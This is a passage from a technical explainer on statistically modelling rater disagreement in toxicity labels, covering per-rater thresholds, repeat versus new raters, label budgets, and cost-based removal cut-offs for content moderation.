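### Keeping a probability for each rater

To keep each rater's response probability, researchers can use the threshold model with one position, $s_n$, for each comment and a separate threshold, $c_j$, and amount of noise, $\sigma_j$, for each rater:

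$$p(\text{toxic} \mid \text{comment } n, \text{rater } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{s_n - c_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

Suppose the headline comment is at 0.30, Ana's threshold is 0.35, Ben's is 0.71, and both have a $\sigma$ of 0.2.

| Comment's position | Ana | Ben | Share in a crowd of 50% Anas | Share in a crowd of 20% Anas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 40% | 2% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 89% | 29% | 59% | 41% |

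The model separates a comment's degree of toxicity, each rater's response probability, and the share of a particular crowd who would call the comment toxic. A gaming forum whose members mostly resemble Ben and a support group whose members mostly resemble Ana could use the same degree of toxicity for each comment and calculate their own shares.

Estimating each rater's threshold and noise level takes many labels, and some raters provide only a few. Assuming that raters' parameters come from a common distribution partly solves this, because it pulls the estimates for poorly measured raters towards the average. Xu and Jurgens call this partial pooling and report that the most successful models of disagreement use it.

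Researchers can add new raters to an existing scale without rebuilding it. *Rating the Raters* kept the positions of hate speech comments and the difficulty of the questions fixed at values estimated from human answers, then placed AI models on the same scale by estimating how severely each one rated comments. A separate scale built from the models' answers alone ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a correlation of 0.92). But the models needed stronger evidence than people did to label a comment dehumanising or violent.

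Repeated labels improve such a model because they show which deviations are noise. If Ben unexpectedly calls a mild joke about religion toxic, he may have wavered, or he may always object to jokes about religion. With only one label, the model has to treat both cases as noise and will overestimate his $\sigma$. *VetScore* found that raters' thresholds for harmful veterinary advice differed considerably, and concluded that the raters were using the scale differently rather than scoring inconsistently. Having the same people rate some of the claims again would directly test that conclusion.

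### Repeats or new raters?

Dataset builders who can afford 20 labels for a comment could ask 20 people once or ten people twice. The better choice depends on what they want to know.

Suppose they want the average response probability in a population, and recruit $m$ raters who each label the comment $k$ times independently. Let $V$ be the variance of the response probabilities across raters, and let $W$ be the average of $p(1-p)$, which is half the self-disagreement rate. The variance of the estimate is

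$$\frac{V}{m} + \frac{W}{mk}$$

The second term depends only on the total number of labels, $mk$. The first depends on the number of people, so repeats do nothing to reduce it. For a fixed number of labels, new raters are always at least as good as repeats. Here are the standard errors (the square roots of the variances) for three crowds with an average response probability of 0.4:

| How to use 20 labels | Everyone at 0.4 | Half at 0.7, half at 0.1 | 40% always answer "toxic", 60% never |
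|---|---|---|---|
| 20 raters, once each | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 raters, twice each | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 raters, four times each | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Repeat labels can still be worthwhile if they are cheaper than labels from new raters. For the middle crowd, where $V$ is 0.09 and $W$ is 0.15, asking each rater twice gives a more precise estimate for the same money when recruiting each rater costs more than 1.2 times the price of a label. That would be unusual on a crowdsourcing site, where one person labels many comments and recruitment costs little per comment. Bringing raters back after two weeks also costs money.

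Researchers can tell how much of a split between raters comes from wavering only by having the same people label the same comments again. They don't need repeats for every comment to estimate a dataset's overall self-disagreement rate. If the true rate is 30%, 1,000 repeated labels give an estimate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few people supply most of them. In a dataset of 10,000 comments with five labels each, those repeats would add only 2% to the number of labels. It would be best to spread them over many raters and over comments with different vote shares, and to wait long enough for people to forget their first answers.

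Dataset builders also have to choose between more raters and more comments. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated this choice by resampling real ratings. The researchers created one artificial model that answered like the raters and another with 30% of its answers scrambled, then checked how many labels a test needed to tell them apart. On a large set of social media comments rated for toxicity, a test based on majority votes needed 500 labels if the researchers ignored that each person had rated a batch of 20 comments. It needed 2,500 when they accounted for this, because one unusual rater affects a whole batch.

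Pandita and colleagues found that the best way to divide labels between raters and comments depended on how they scored the models. When they used majority votes, one rater per comment was enough, which left more labels for different comments. When they measured how closely the models matched the distribution of ratings, the successful design with the fewest labels had 20 raters per comment. They did not study repeat ratings by the same rater.

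Some comments need more raters than others. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest assigning more raters to comments that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear ones, and Jigsaw similarly added raters where the first answers were uncertain. This saves money but can miss slight toxicity. If every rater has a 0.3 probability of calling a comment toxic, the first three will all answer "not toxic" 34% of the time, and a rule that stops after three matching answers would record the comment as harmless. Sending a random sample of apparently clear comments to more raters would show how often this happens.

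### Setting a cut-off for action

Gordon and colleagues argue against relying on soft labels alone because a website must either remove a comment or keep it. Even if a model predicts the distribution of labels perfectly, many people may disagree with the resulting decision. The site can still store the labels as probabilities and apply a cut-off when it has to act.

Suppose leaving up a comment costs $L$ for each reader who finds it toxic, and removing it costs $R$ for each reader who doesn't. If a share $p$ of readers find it toxic, removal is the cheaper choice when $pL > (1-p)R$, or

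$$p > \frac{R}{R+L}$$

A site that considers a wrongful removal twice as bad as a wrongful approval should remove comments when $p$ is above two thirds. A majority vote uses a cut-off of one half, which is right only if the two mistakes are equally bad.

Most sites can also ask a moderator to review a comment. If $L$ is 1, $R$ is 2 and the loss from a review is 0.25, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to leave comments up when $p$ is below 0.25, remove them when it is above 0.875, and review everything in between. A comment for which every rater has a response probability of 0.3 should therefore go to a moderator. If the site had used the deconvolution, the comment's share would be 0 and nobody would review it.

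The share of readers who object to a comment is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Suppose everyone finds the headline comment "slightly toxic", while 25% of readers take "I know which street you live on" as an extremely toxic threat and the rest see nothing toxic in it. If the site scores the harm of slight toxicity as 1 and extreme toxicity as 10, the average harm per reader is 1 for the headline comment and 2.5 for the street comment. If removing either comment would do a harm of 2 per reader, the site should leave up the headline comment and remove the street comment.

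A few raters can't reliably place a comment on the correct side of a nearby cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.25 and a true share of 0.3, five raters would get it right only 47% of the time, and reaching 95% would take more than 200 raters. Sites therefore have to rely on models that learn from many comments at once, and the training labels must distinguish a comment at 0.3 from one at 0.
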